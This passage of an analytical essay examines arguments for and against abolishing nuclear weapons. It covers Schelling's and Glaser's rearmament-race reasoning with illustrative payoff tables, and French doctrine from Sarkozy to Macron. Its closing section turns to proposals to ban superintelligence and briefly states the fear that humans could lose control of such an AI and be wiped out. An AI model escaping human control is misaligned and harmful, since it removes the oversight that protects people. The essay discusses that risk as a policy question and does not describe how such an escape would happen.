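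A state that could shoot down a few missiles would worry less about a few hidden warheads. Sagan thought that if governments built missile defences together, under agreed rules, they could take the last steps to zero with less fear of cheating. Glaser worried that defences would also affect the race to rebuild weapons. If one state can stop half the missiles that its rival launches, the rival has to build twenty weapons to land ten. The two governments would then have to match each other's defences as well as each other's factories, which would be difficult because nobody can be sure how well a defence works until someone attacks it.

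Another proposal would give an international body a nuclear force, so that a violator would never be the only one with the bomb. Glaser objected that if each great power had a veto, the force could not be used against any of them, and if they had no veto, each would have to worry that the others might turn it against them. A country might also capture the weapons with ordinary troops. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling had doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons on a major country merely because it had renounced the treaty and begun to rearm. He also thought that a force strong enough to defeat any combination of national armies would amount to a world government.

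### Why Glaser preferred small arsenals

Glaser thought the United States might go down to somewhere between several dozen and a couple of hundred warheads if other nuclear states made suitable cuts. A country with fifty warheads on submarines can still retaliate against a rival that has hidden ten or gained a three-month lead in building more. It can therefore accept less perfect inspection, and it has time to check whether an alarming report is true.

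Small arsenals would also make a country's safety less dependent on friendly relations. Leaders with some survivable weapons in reserve could let a minor quarrel pass, while leaders in a disarmed world would have to treat it as a possible reason to reconsider the whole agreement. Glaser pointed out that nuclear war could still happen after disarmament, though less quickly. Over a long enough period, it might even be more likely than if the great powers had each kept a few weapons.

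He admitted that small forces were less sturdy than large ones. A given amount of cheating matters more against fifty warheads than against two thousand, and if many of the fifty were easy to destroy, an enemy might be tempted to strike first. Missile defences make this worse. *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017), a report on workshops about deep cuts, cites the physicist George Lewis, who expected trouble once the largest nuclear powers went below 500 warheads each. At that level a government might doubt that enough of its missiles would get through, and start building again.

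Roger Speed, who commented on the chapter in the same volume, questioned whether small arsenals would achieve much. A hundred warheads could destroy any country as a functioning society, so war between two small nuclear powers would still be a catastrophe. He also wondered why a government that intended to keep nuclear weapons would go down to 200 when it felt safer with 1,500. These are good reasons to doubt that small arsenals would satisfy people who want an end to nuclear danger, but they don't show that zero would be any safer.

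### Illustration: a rearmament game

Suppose two rival states have disarmed and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to rearm. Each does best if both stay disarmed, which is worth 4. A state that rearms alone gets 3, because it gains an advantage but loses a good agreement. If both rearm, each gets 2. A state that stays disarmed while its rival rearms gets 0.

If the chance that the other state rearms is p, staying disarmed is worth 4(1 − p) on average and rearming is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p. Rearming is therefore better once p is more than one in three. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both governments would most like neither to rearm, but each will rearm if it becomes too unsure that the other will stay disarmed.

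The threshold depends on how much a state loses from each of two mistakes. It loses 1 (4 minus 3) if it rearms when its rival does not, and 2 (2 minus 0) if it fails to rearm when its rival does. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. The table shows how the threshold changes with the payoffs.

| Situation | Both keep the agreement | Rearm alone | Both rearm | Caught unprepared | Rearm if the chance that the rival does exceeds |
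|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Each side keeps a small survivable arsenal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 83% |
| The state caught unprepared can catch up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Others punish a state that rearms alone | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| It can catch up, and others punish | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Rearming alone brings a large gain | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Always |

The second row shows Glaser's case for small arsenals, where "rearming" means building beyond the agreed number. A state that is caught unprepared still has weapons of its own, so it ends up only slightly worse off than in an open race and can tolerate a lot of suspicion. The 83 per cent threshold depends on that loss being small. If being caught unprepared were worth 1 instead of 1.8, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

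In the last row, rearming is better whatever the other side does, so even a government certain of its rival's good faith will rearm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot prevent it. Keeping small arsenals does not help if it only raises the worst payoff to 1.8. It would help if the ability to retaliate made a rival so hard to coerce that there was no gain from building more weapons.

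The critics do not all assume the same game. Schelling's account of a crisis fits the first row, since his governments rearm only because they fear that others will. His account of war is closer to the last row, because a country that is losing, or could force a surrender, may gain more from having the only bomb than from keeping the treaty. Glaser mostly assumed the basic game too, but he thought a state would also worry about an adversary willing to run high risks for an advantage. Waltz's flat prediction that sensible leaders would cheat sounds like the last row, but his reasoning combined the first and last rows, since he expected some governments to be tempted and the rest to follow out of fear.

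Glaser also noticed that some states might prefer everyone having nuclear weapons to no one having them. Pakistan has a weaker army than India, so it might feel safer if both had the bomb than if neither did. Such a state would rearm even if it were sure its rival would not, and a rival that understood this would have to rearm too.

The danger grows with the number of countries. Suppose that nine former nuclear powers each have only a 5 per cent chance of rearming in a crisis. For any one of them, the chance that at least one of the other eight will rearm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, which is just enough to make it rearm too in the basic game. This exaggerates the problem, because Britain would be much less likely to rearm in response to France than to Russia. Still, modest doubts about each country could add up to serious doubt about the agreement.

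In the basic game, suspicion below the threshold can fade because both sides stay disarmed and see nothing alarming. Above the threshold, each side rearms, which confirms the other's suspicion. Reppy and Kelleher wrote that a stable system needs relationships that correct themselves after a disturbance, and in this game that correction fails above the threshold. They also complained that models of deterrence leave out ordinary human errors, such as ignoring evidence that contradicts one's beliefs. A government convinced that its rival was rearming might discount an inspector's report that it was not.

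### Could factories deter factories?

Supporters of zero reply to Schelling that the ability to rebuild can itself prevent a race. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces this argument to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy. The plan would have put an international authority in charge of all dangerous nuclear facilities. The authority could not have stopped a country from seizing the plants on its own territory, so the report proposed spreading them among the major powers. A government that seized its own plants would gain little, because the others could do the same.

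The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested in 1960 that a base for rapid mobilisation might be especially valuable under arms control, and in a 1984 book he wrote that it could leave states with nothing to gain from breakout. The writer Jonathan Schell built a system on the idea in *The Abolition*, published the same year. Nations would give up their weapons but stay ready, by agreement, to make new ones. In this "weaponless deterrence", he wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Sagan argued similarly in 2010 that the option of rearming would reassure governments enough to disarm without complete confidence in the agreement, and would deter them from leaving because each would know that the others could rearm too.

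If they are right, a state caught unprepared can catch up before it suffers much, as in the third row of the table. Schelling considered the same possibility, suggesting that former nuclear powers might make it known that they would promptly answer any rearmament with their own. But he added that they might do so by rushing to build a weapon and using it on the enemy's nuclear facilities.

A country's ability to rebuild nuclear weapons deters its rivals from rebuilding theirs only if its factories survive until it needs them. A country can hide a missile submarine at sea, but a large enrichment plant stays in one place, and inspectors would already have told everyone where it was. In June 2025 American aircraft used conventional weapons to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, including one deep under a mountain. A great power could defend its plants much better than Iran did and spread the work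 among more sites. Even so, its rivals would have a reason to plan such an attack, and it would know that.

Governments could protect themselves by rebuilding faster than an enemy could strike. Michael Mazarr's 1997 scheme for "virtual" arsenals would have kept warheads and missiles apart but allowed a country to assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Two RAND analysts proposed in 1993 that the great powers be able to rebuild hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. Such preparations would make latent deterrence more believable, but they would also help anyone who decided to break out and leave less time to check whether an alarm was false. Both schemes keep some weapons or their main parts, so they are closer to Glaser's small arsenals than to Schell's abolition. Ford concluded that the ability to rebuild could at least help governments make further cuts,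 even if it proved unable to support a world without nuclear weapons.

Supporters of Global Zero can also draw on *Arms and Influence*, where Schelling allowed that some instability can make people careful. A canoe may be safer than a rowing boat if the passengers are afraid to fight in it. Similarly, leaders might avoid serious quarrels if they knew that any of them could restart the nuclear arms race. But in the nervous world Schelling described, fear of a race would also lead states to start one.

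### Would anyone punish the violator, and would the bomb be worth having?

Sagan thought that a world without nuclear weapons would enforce its rules better than today's world does. Nuclear powers sometimes tolerate a new nuclear state because their own large arsenals protect them from it. Without those arsenals, they would have a much stronger reason to stop a state from building nuclear weapons. Glaser opposed abolition but agreed on this point. He argued that a single violator would be so dangerous that other states might well use conventional force against it, and that many more governments would consider this legitimate if everyone had agreed to disarm. He still worried that those states might notice the violation too late, or that each might leave the fighting to the others.

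In the game, punishment raises the threshold from 33 to 60 per cent, but only if the violator is weak enough to punish. Schell admitted this difficulty in *The Power of Abolition*, his reply to Perkovich and Acton. If Russia broke the agreement, he wrote, no other country could do anything to stop it "except, of course, return to nuclear armament". Enforcement is therefore least reliable against the former nuclear powers, which would fear one another most. It may also be hard to tell from aggression, since a country that bombs its rival's plutonium plant may call this enforcement while the rival calls it the start of a war.

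Alex Bollfrass, then working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that Schelling greatly overrated what a few bombs could do. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass, following the writer Ward Wilson, held that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy gave up only when its armies faced certain defeat. If a handful of bombs could not defeat an army, governments would feel less need to race for them. Bollfrass also expected that the great powers would have accepted this before disarming, since otherwise they would have kept their weapons.

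The period from 1945 to 1949 gives him some support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it neither attacked Soviet nuclear facilities nor forced the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly. This counts against Schelling's statement that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt", but it is not conclusive, because the two countries were not at war and few Americans wanted another war. When the United States was at war, in 1945, it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. Historians still disagree about how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

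Schelling would also have argued that bombs can be useful without defeating armies. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy to think of nuclear weapons as instruments in a "war of nerve". According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he considered the destruction of any target incidental to the message it would send. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and one side would soon prefer an all-out first strike. This objection is strong when both sides have the bomb but does not apply when only one does, which is why a government might be so afraid of finishing second in a race to rebuild.

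The other part of Bollfrass's argument assumes that governments will keep the beliefs they held when they disarmed. A new leader, or a country losing a war, might reconsider. A race can begin if each government merely suspects that its rival believes the bomb is decisive, even if it isn't.

### What governments would forget

Schelling assumed that nobody could forget how to build nuclear weapons, but the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons designers depend heavily on judgment they acquire from colleagues and tests, which no document fully records. If a generation passed without anyone designing or testing a bomb, much of that skill would disappear, and a later government would have to develop it again.

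The American weapons programme, for example, stopped making a classified material called Fogbank around 1989 and needed more of it about a decade later to refurbish the W76 warhead. By then it had dismantled the plant, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had done the work had left. Engineers needed years to make the material properly. They eventually discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. The United States had this difficulty even though it still had thousands of warheads and large, well-funded laboratories.

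But Fogbank was part of an advanced thermonuclear warhead, and a government in a hurry could settle for something much simpler. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design first, and South Africa never tested any of the six weapons it built to a similar basic design. The main obstacle to making such a bomb is getting enough highly enriched uranium, and a country that still had enough could probably build one long after its last experienced designer had died.

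Forgetting would therefore slow a race without preventing it. That should help, since other states would have more time to respond before the first weapon was ready. But states would forget at different rates. A government could keep a small team of designers in practice without touching any fissile material, and that team would be much harder to detect than a plutonium plant. Countries would gradually become less sure how fast their rivals could rebuild, and Glaser's first condition was that they could all rebuild equally fast.

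The loss of expertise also weakens the case for latent deterrence. For the knowledge of how to rebuild to deter a violator, governments have to preserve it by keeping trained people and working laboratories. Ford listed retaining knowledge, and the tendency of such programmes to wither over time, among the main practical difficulties. Supporters of zero can hope that knowledge of the bomb fades or that every state can rebuild it quickly, but the more that knowledge fades, the less they can rely on quick rebuilding.

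### Rearming by agreement

Schelling suggested a way out of the race in a single sentence, which he hedged with "might, just might". If a crisis made rearmament unavoidable, the rivals could agree to rearm together. Each would build an arsenal just large enough to deter the other, and the inspectors who had been checking that nobody had weapons would check that nobody built more than the agreed number. The rivals would end up with something like the small arsenals that Glaser recommended, and neither would be caught unprepared.

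Governments would have trouble negotiating such an agreement during a crisis. Each would suspect the others of talking to gain time, and whichever could build fastest would have the least reason to wait. They could settle the terms years earlier, when they trusted one another and did not know who would be ahead. But the plan would work only if all of them could rebuild at about the same speed, so they would have to maintain matching factories and trained staff indefinitely for making the weapons they had given up.

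## Why did France say that disarmament must wait for a safer world?

At Global Zero's launch in Paris in December 2008, Gérard Errera, the most senior official in the French foreign ministry, asked the conference not to be naive. He said that getting rid of more nuclear weapons would not persuade countries that broke their commitments to start respecting them. Tertrais quoted the speech in *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament* as typical of French thinking. French officials asked what would have to change before the last weapon was gone, while Schelling and Glaser worried about what would happen afterward. Unlike these academic critics, the officials also had an arsenal to defend.

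### The official position

On 21 March 2008, French president Nicolas Sarkozy presented a new missile submarine in Cherbourg. In his speech, *Presentation of « Le Terrible » Submarine in Cherbourg* (Sarkozy, 2008), he announced that France would cut its air-launched nuclear weapons by a third. That would leave France with fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum, and none in reserve. He called the deterrent "the nation's life insurance policy" and denied that France kept it for prestige.

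He attached two principles to any further cuts. "Strict sufficiency" meant keeping the arsenal at the lowest level that the strategic situation allowed. Reciprocity meant that other countries had to act too. He asked them to ratify the test ban, dismantle their test sites, stop producing fissile material for weapons, be more open about their arsenals, and negotiate a ban on short- and intermediate-range missiles launched from the ground. France had already ratified the test ban, dismantled its Pacific test site, begun dismantling its plants for weapons material, and scrapped its land-based missiles.

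Much of this resembles the programme that Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn had published the year before, but Sarkozy did not mention a world without nuclear weapons. His government had carried out several of their steps without adopting their goal. It had also acted first, and others had done little to follow. Tertrais pointed out in *France and Nuclear Abolition* (2009) that no other nuclear power had dismantled its facilities in this way, and he thought it hard to blame the French for expecting others to catch up before France went further.

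The defence White Paper that followed in June 2008 left nuclear policy largely unchanged. It defined the "vital interests" that the weapons protect as France's identity and existence as a nation-state, in particular its territory, its population and the free exercise of its sovereignty.

After Obama's speech in Prague, France looked isolated. It was the only one of the five nuclear powers in the NPT that did not openly support total nuclear disarmament as an aim in itself. Diplomats bridged the difference with compromise wording. In the *L'Aquila Statement on Non-Proliferation* of July 2009, G8 leaders committed to "creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons". Tertrais reported that France saw this sentence as a milestone. In September the Security Council, with Obama presiding, unanimously adopted Resolution 1887 (full text in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security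 Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). The Council used almost the same phrase, and added that disarmament should promote international stability and rest on "undiminished security for all".

Both governments could accept this because they could read it differently. Obama saw creating the conditions as work that should begin at once, while the French thought the conditions had to exist before anyone gave up the last weapons. Neither text specifies what the conditions are or who would decide whether they had been met. Much of Sarkozy's speech to the Council was about Iran and North Korea, which he said were doing exactly the opposite of what the meeting was for.

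### Suez and the American guarantee

In 1956 British and French troops landed in Egypt to retake the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union threatened them with rockets, and the United States, their ally, put financial pressure on Britain to make them stop. Tertrais explained that the two countries drew opposite lessons. Britain decided to influence Washington by working more closely with it, and was satisfied with weapons it could fire independently. France decided it had to be able to build every part of its deterrent itself, which cost more.

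The French programme predated Suez. In *European Deterrence at a Crossroads*, Chevreuil (2025), a French diplomat writing in a personal capacity, traced its conception to 1954. He described the bomb as a hedge within NATO in case the American nuclear guarantee weakened. Suez strengthened France's existing doubts about that guarantee.

France built its bomb because it did not trust the American nuclear umbrella, so it has an obvious objection to zero. Without nuclear weapons, it would depend on other governments to keep the agreement, on inspectors to catch those that did not, and on allies to help if the inspectors failed. Yet Tertrais noted that France might find it easier to disarm if the United States kept its weapons, because the umbrella would remain as a last line of defence for Europe. If the Americans disarmed first, France might be unable to follow.

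The comparison with life insurance depends on how quickly the world can change. Tertrais wrote in 2009 that most French leaders and analysts thought a major new threat to Europe could plausibly emerge within 15 to 20 years. France already had the weapons, which took about a tenth of its defence budget, so it might as well keep them. Sarkozy had said at Cherbourg that France ran no risk of invasion in the next 15 years. France has not been invaded, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine before those 15 years were over. France had taken about a decade to get from the decisions of 1954 to its first nuclear bombers on alert in 1964, so a government that waited for the threat to appear could well have been too late.

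This is a good argument for caution, but it is hard to say what conditions would lead France to disarm. If France keeps nuclear weapons in case relations suddenly get worse, better relations today do not remove its reason for keeping them. French leaders have also named quite different conditions over the years.

| Year | Speaker | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Charles de Gaulle | Other countries no longer have the means to destroy France |
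| 1998 | Lionel Jospin, prime minister | General and complete disarmament |
| 2000 | Jacques Chirac, president | The risks end, and states disarm generally and verifiably, not only of nuclear weapons |
| 2006 | Chirac | France's overall security is maintained, and every country shows the will to make progress |
| 2008 | Sarkozy | Other countries reciprocate |

The other nuclear powers could meet Sarkozy's condition by copying what France had done, but nobody knows how to meet Jospin's. Even Sarkozy's call for reciprocity was less definite than it sounded, because French leaders also insisted that the size of their arsenal did not depend on anyone else's. Tertrais doubted that France would feel obliged to make cuts even if the United States and Russia cut to 2,000 weapons each.

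### What Article VI requires

France joined the NPT only in 1992. French diplomats stressed that Article VI refers to general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces as well. They counted France's work against chemical and biological weapons, landmines and small arms as part of its record under the article, along with its help to Russia in reducing nuclear dangers.

In 2009, Tertrais's *Advancing the Disarmament Debate* listed the nuclear powers' usual arguments. They said that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline and also calls for conventional disarmament, which states without nuclear weapons have hardly attempted. They also said that they had ended their arms race, and that slow disarmament is not comparable to a secret weapons programme because the treaty is mainly about stopping the spread of the bomb. The claim about the arms race is much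 harder to defend now that China is building up its forces quickly and other nuclear powers are expanding theirs.

The treaty's preamble gives the French reading some support, since it refers to easing international tension to make disarmament easier and to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. But a preamble does not create obligations, and Article VI lists the subjects of negotiation side by side. Tertrais himself called them distinct and saw no clear order of priority among them. If he is right, the lack of conventional disarmament does not excuse a government from negotiating on nuclear weapons. May and two Stanford colleagues noted that nobody had seriously discussed general disarmament since the 1960s. The United States proposed a plan for it in 1961 and has never withdrawn it, but governments have largely ignored it. Requiring general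 disarmament first would therefore make nuclear disarmament depend on a negotiation that does not exist.

Two later texts also count against the French position. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Tertrais replied that the opinion created no new binding obligation. No advisory opinion does, but the judges were describing an obligation that they thought already existed. Then, at the NPT conference of 2000, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of thirteen agreed steps. French diplomats preferred to cite the decisions of the 1995 conference, and France could fairly say it had kept most of the promises made there. In Resolution 1887 the Security Council restated Article VI without its reference to ending the arms race "at an early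 date".

France argues, with good reason, that Article VI does not oblige it to disarm now, or alone. The article gives much less support for a right to postpone negotiations until the world is safer.

### Must politics change first?

Tertrais, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, often explained official French policy to foreign readers, but in *The Illogic of Zero* he argued his own case and went further than his government had in public. He thought states would have to settle most of the disputes that had dominated world politics since the late 1940s before they could disarm, including Kashmir, Palestine, Taiwan, the division of Korea and the security of Europe. Some supporters of zero hoped that abolition would remove a source of division between the United States, Russia and China and so free them to cooperate, but Tertrais thought they had the order backwards.

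Tertrais's best example is American conventional strength. Russia and China value nuclear weapons partly because they could not match the United States without them, so they would want limits on American precision weapons and missile defences before giving up their own deterrents. Tertrais quoted George Perkovich, a leading supporter of abolition, who admitted that the world had no experience of negotiating such complicated limits. Perkovich also saw nothing in the previous twenty years to suggest that the United States would accept the kind of limits China might want.

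Tertrais expected that before joining an American initiative for abolition, France would want proliferation verifiably stopped, the treaties on conventional, chemical and biological weapons fully working, a more democratic Russia on better terms with its neighbours, and a stable Middle East from Morocco to Pakistan. But he thought France would find it much harder to refuse if Russia and China took part, because Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden would press it to follow. On this account, French policy depends on which countries are pressing for abolition as well as on how safe the world has become.

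Many Americans agreed that political change had to come before disarmament, including the congressional commission on America's strategic posture that Perry and Schlesinger led in 2009. Schlesinger opposed abolition outright and Perry campaigned for it, so a person could accept the commission's finding and still support abolition. Supporters and opponents of abolition disagreed about what to do in the meantime, even about modest steps. The commissioners could not agree on whether the Senate should ratify the test ban, which France had ratified eleven years earlier.

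### Glaser's paradox

Glaser argued that if disarmament needs good relations, it would become possible only when most of the danger had already gone. Great powers that trusted one another enough to give up their last weapons safely would be very unlikely to fight a nuclear war even if they kept them. Britain and France, for example, could destroy each other, but few people worry that they will.

The invented figures below illustrate how much depends on this. They are based on Schelling's argument that a disarmed world is more dangerous than an armed one when relations are bad.

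| Relations between the great powers | Yearly risk of nuclear war with small arsenals | Yearly risk at zero | Effect of abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.5% | 1% | Risk doubles |
| Mixed | 0.05% | 0.05% | None |
| Friendly | 0.005% | 0.001% | Risk falls by 0.004 points |

If relations improve from hostile to friendly while the powers keep small arsenals, the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.005 per cent, a reduction of 99 per cent. Abolishing those arsenals then removes most of the remaining risk, but this is less than 1 per cent of the original risk.

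The remaining risk may still be worth removing. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, cutting the annual risk by 0.004 percentage points would save an average of 40,000 lives a year. Glaser's paradox shows that abolition would add much less safety than better relations would, but it could still add some.

The possibility that relations will sour again is a bigger problem. In the table, abolition lowers risk by 0.004 points in a friendly year and raises it by 0.5 points in a hostile one. If every year were either friendly or hostile, abolition would reduce overall risk only if fewer than about one year in 126 were hostile. This puts numbers on the French worry about a sudden reversal. The result depends entirely on the assumption in the first row. If a disarmed world were no more dangerous than a world of small arsenals when relations were bad, abolition would never raise risk and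 would sometimes lower it.

Supporters of zero also dispute the idea that relations improve on their own and disarmament merely follows. Tertrais accepted that arms control can help to change politics, and called the relationship between the two "a two-way street". But he distinguished arms control from disarmament. The superpowers had negotiated limits since 1969 but began to reduce their weapons only in the late 1980s, after the political atmosphere had changed.

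The dates only partly support Glaser. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987, so a change of leader did come first. But the Berlin Wall stood for almost two more years, during which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched missiles being destroyed. The treaty probably helped end the Cold War, as well as being a sign that it was ending. If so, disarmament produced some of the benefit that he credited to better relations.

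The 1990s are a problem for the argument that disarmament should wait for a safer world. Relations between Washington and Moscow were better than they had been for half a century, and the two governments cut their arsenals by many thousands of warheads, but neither tried to negotiate the elimination of those arsenals. Glaser's paradox may help to explain this. Governments can agree to abolish nuclear weapons only when relations are good, but by then the danger may no longer seem urgent enough for them to try.

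### Does the goal do harm in the meantime?

Most supporters of zero agreed that it was a distant goal and defended it as a vision that would guide policy in the meantime. Tertrais answered that the vision itself could make nuclear weapons more dangerous.

He expected that a government committed to abolition would struggle to fund its nuclear forces or keep good scientists, engineers and soldiers in them, and that accidents might become more likely. He pointed to the American bomber incident of August 2007 and to missile parts the United States had mistakenly sent to Taiwan. These incidents show that neglect is dangerous, but the goal of zero did not cause them. The parts went to Taiwan in 2006, before the four statesmen had published anything, and George W. Bush was president both times.

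Obama's presidency was a better test of the prediction, which turned out to be wrong. His administration increased spending on the weapons laboratories and planned to replace America's missile submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. It did so partly to win Republican votes in the Senate for New START. In Prague, Obama had promised to pursue zero and to keep an effective arsenal until it was reached, and French analysts had doubted that he could do both. The skills survived, but the spending on the arsenal made his pursuit of zero less believable.

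Tertrais also thought that very deep cuts might lead Western countries to threaten civilian populations again, since a small force cannot cover many military targets. France, for example, threatens an enemy's "centers of political, economic and military power", most of which are in cities.

Tertrais also expected Japan and Turkey to feel less sure of American protection, whatever Washington told them. Several US allies have since lost confidence in that protection, but not because of disarmament.

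Tertrais's warning about disappointed hopes has held up better. He wrote that if the nuclear powers proclaimed a goal of zero and then failed to reach it, non-aligned countries could use the failure as a reason or a pretext for refusing to strengthen the rules against proliferation. In July 2017, after years of slow progress, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States declared the same day that they would never join. Frustration with the nuclear powers was clearly one reason for the ban. But the states that supported it stayed in the NPT and went on accepting inspections, so resentment has not yet done the damage Tertrais feared. It is also doubtful that the goal of zero created the resentment. For decades before 2007, non-nuclear states had been demanding that the nuclear powers honour Article VI, and they would hardly have been happier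 if those powers had openly rejected abolition.

Finally, Tertrais and the French government feared that talk of abolition would distract attention from Iran and North Korea. Tertrais borrowed a comparison from Harold Brown, who said that the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty outlawing war, became a substitute for difficult actions or an excuse for avoiding them. The Obama administration does not fit the comparison well. It secured tougher sanctions on Iran in 2010 and, with France and four other powers, negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea continued to build weapons, as it had under Bush.

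Tertrais nonetheless thought that the United States and Russia could give up most of their weapons, and he wanted the test ban to take effect soon. He could imagine abolition before 2045 if Russia and China changed politically.

### French dissenters

Few prominent people in France have called for abolition. Tertrais described an article in *Le Monde* on 14 October 2009 as "a rare exception". Two former prime ministers, Alain Juppé of the right and Michel Rocard of the left, wrote it with Alain Richard, a former defence minister, and Bernard Norlain, a retired air force general. Their headline called worldwide nuclear disarmament the only answer to "anarchic" proliferation, the opposite of what Errera had told Global Zero. But they wanted all the nuclear powers to disarm, not France alone, so they were closer to official policy than the headline suggests.

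They had run the French state, and they reached the same conclusion as Shultz and Perry. But France kept its doctrine, even after Juppé became Sarkozy's defence minister a year later and then his foreign minister.

Academic critics have since challenged the assumptions behind that doctrine. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has argued that governments are overconfident about their control of nuclear weapons, because luck as well as good management has prevented unwanted explosions. This weakens the comparison with life insurance, since an ordinary policy doesn't endanger the people it covers, while a government that keeps nuclear weapons against a future threat risks an accident or a mistaken launch for as long as it waits.

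### A larger arsenal

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said that it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its decline is good evidence for the French view that disarmament depends on politics. Yet Russia still promised to respect the limits after it was no longer willing to let inspectors in, so an agreement can restrain governments for a while after they stop trusting each other.

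A few weeks later, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, the French president described the rules of arms control as a field of ruins (Macron, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). The United States had left the treaty on missile defences, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had collapsed after long-standing Russian violations, and China would not join any such treaty. In the same speech he announced the larger French arsenal and the secrecy about its size. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) called the increase the first since 1992.

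Macron justified the increase by citing improvements in rivals' defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would act together, and proliferation. He denied that France was joining an arms race, saying it did not need as many weapons as its rivals. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, repeated that France does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' forces. France is not trying to match anyone's warheads, but if it builds more because others have better defences, and they respond by improving those defences again, that is still an arms race.

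Strict sufficiency allowed for an increase from the start, because an arsenal meant to be as small as circumstances permit can grow when they get worse. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure the French Ministry for the Armed Forces published after the speech, maintains that neither the increase nor the secrecy changes France's commitment to the lowest possible level. The secrecy is harder to reconcile with earlier French policy than the increase, since Sarkozy had presented openness as part of France's contribution to disarmament and had asked other countries to copy it.

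One of France's earlier measures still limits its arsenal somewhat. France dismantled its plants for making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so it has to recycle existing material for new warheads. It probably has enough for a moderate increase, but the measure shows that steps taken in good times can still constrain a government after relations worsen, especially if they are expensive to reverse.

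Macron also gave the deterrent a larger role in Europe. In his 2020 speech at the École de Guerre, *Discours du Président Emmanuel Macron sur la stratégie de défense*, he offered European partners a dialogue about deterrence and a part in French exercises. In 2026 he named eight countries, including Germany, Britain and Poland, that had agreed to cooperate, and said that French nuclear aircraft might at times deploy on allied territory. The French president alone will still decide whether to use the weapons. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the offer as continuous with Gaullist policy and cites Michel Debré, one of that policy's architects, who said in 1972 that French interests extended beyond the country's borders. But as more allies come to rely on French weapons, France will find it harder to give them up. A future president may have to satisfy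 Poland and Germany as well as consider, as de Gaulle did, whether France would be safe without the bomb.

Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, found that Macron's speech preserved a relative political consensus in France despite strong criticism beforehand. One critic, writing for the news agency Pressenza, accused Macron of violating Article VI and noted that he had not used the word "disarmament". He did say that a world without nuclear weapons must remain "our horizon", which is more than Sarkozy had said at Cherbourg. He also predicted that the next half-century would be an age of nuclear weapons.

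Under his plan for the meantime, European governments would first strengthen their forces, agree among themselves on what their security requires, and then negotiate with Russia over limits on certain conventional weapons and on where each side may station them. He hoped to bring in the United States and China later and to include nuclear weapons "on an equitable basis".

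## What would it mean for rival states to hold back on advanced AI together?

The most far-reaching proposals for AI set conditions for building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has such a system yet, whereas French leaders set conditions for giving up weapons that France already had. Supporters of these proposals fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence and that it might then wipe out humanity, whichever country built it.

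On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A scientist who signed the statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, unlike the 2023 proposal for a temporary pause.

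The statement does not specify who would judge whether the scientists agreed or how anyone would check compliance. French conditions for disarmament were just as vague, but if governments cannot agree that those conditions have been met, France keeps its bombs. Under the statement, the same kind of disagreement keeps the ban on superintelligence in force.

### A draft agreement with numbers

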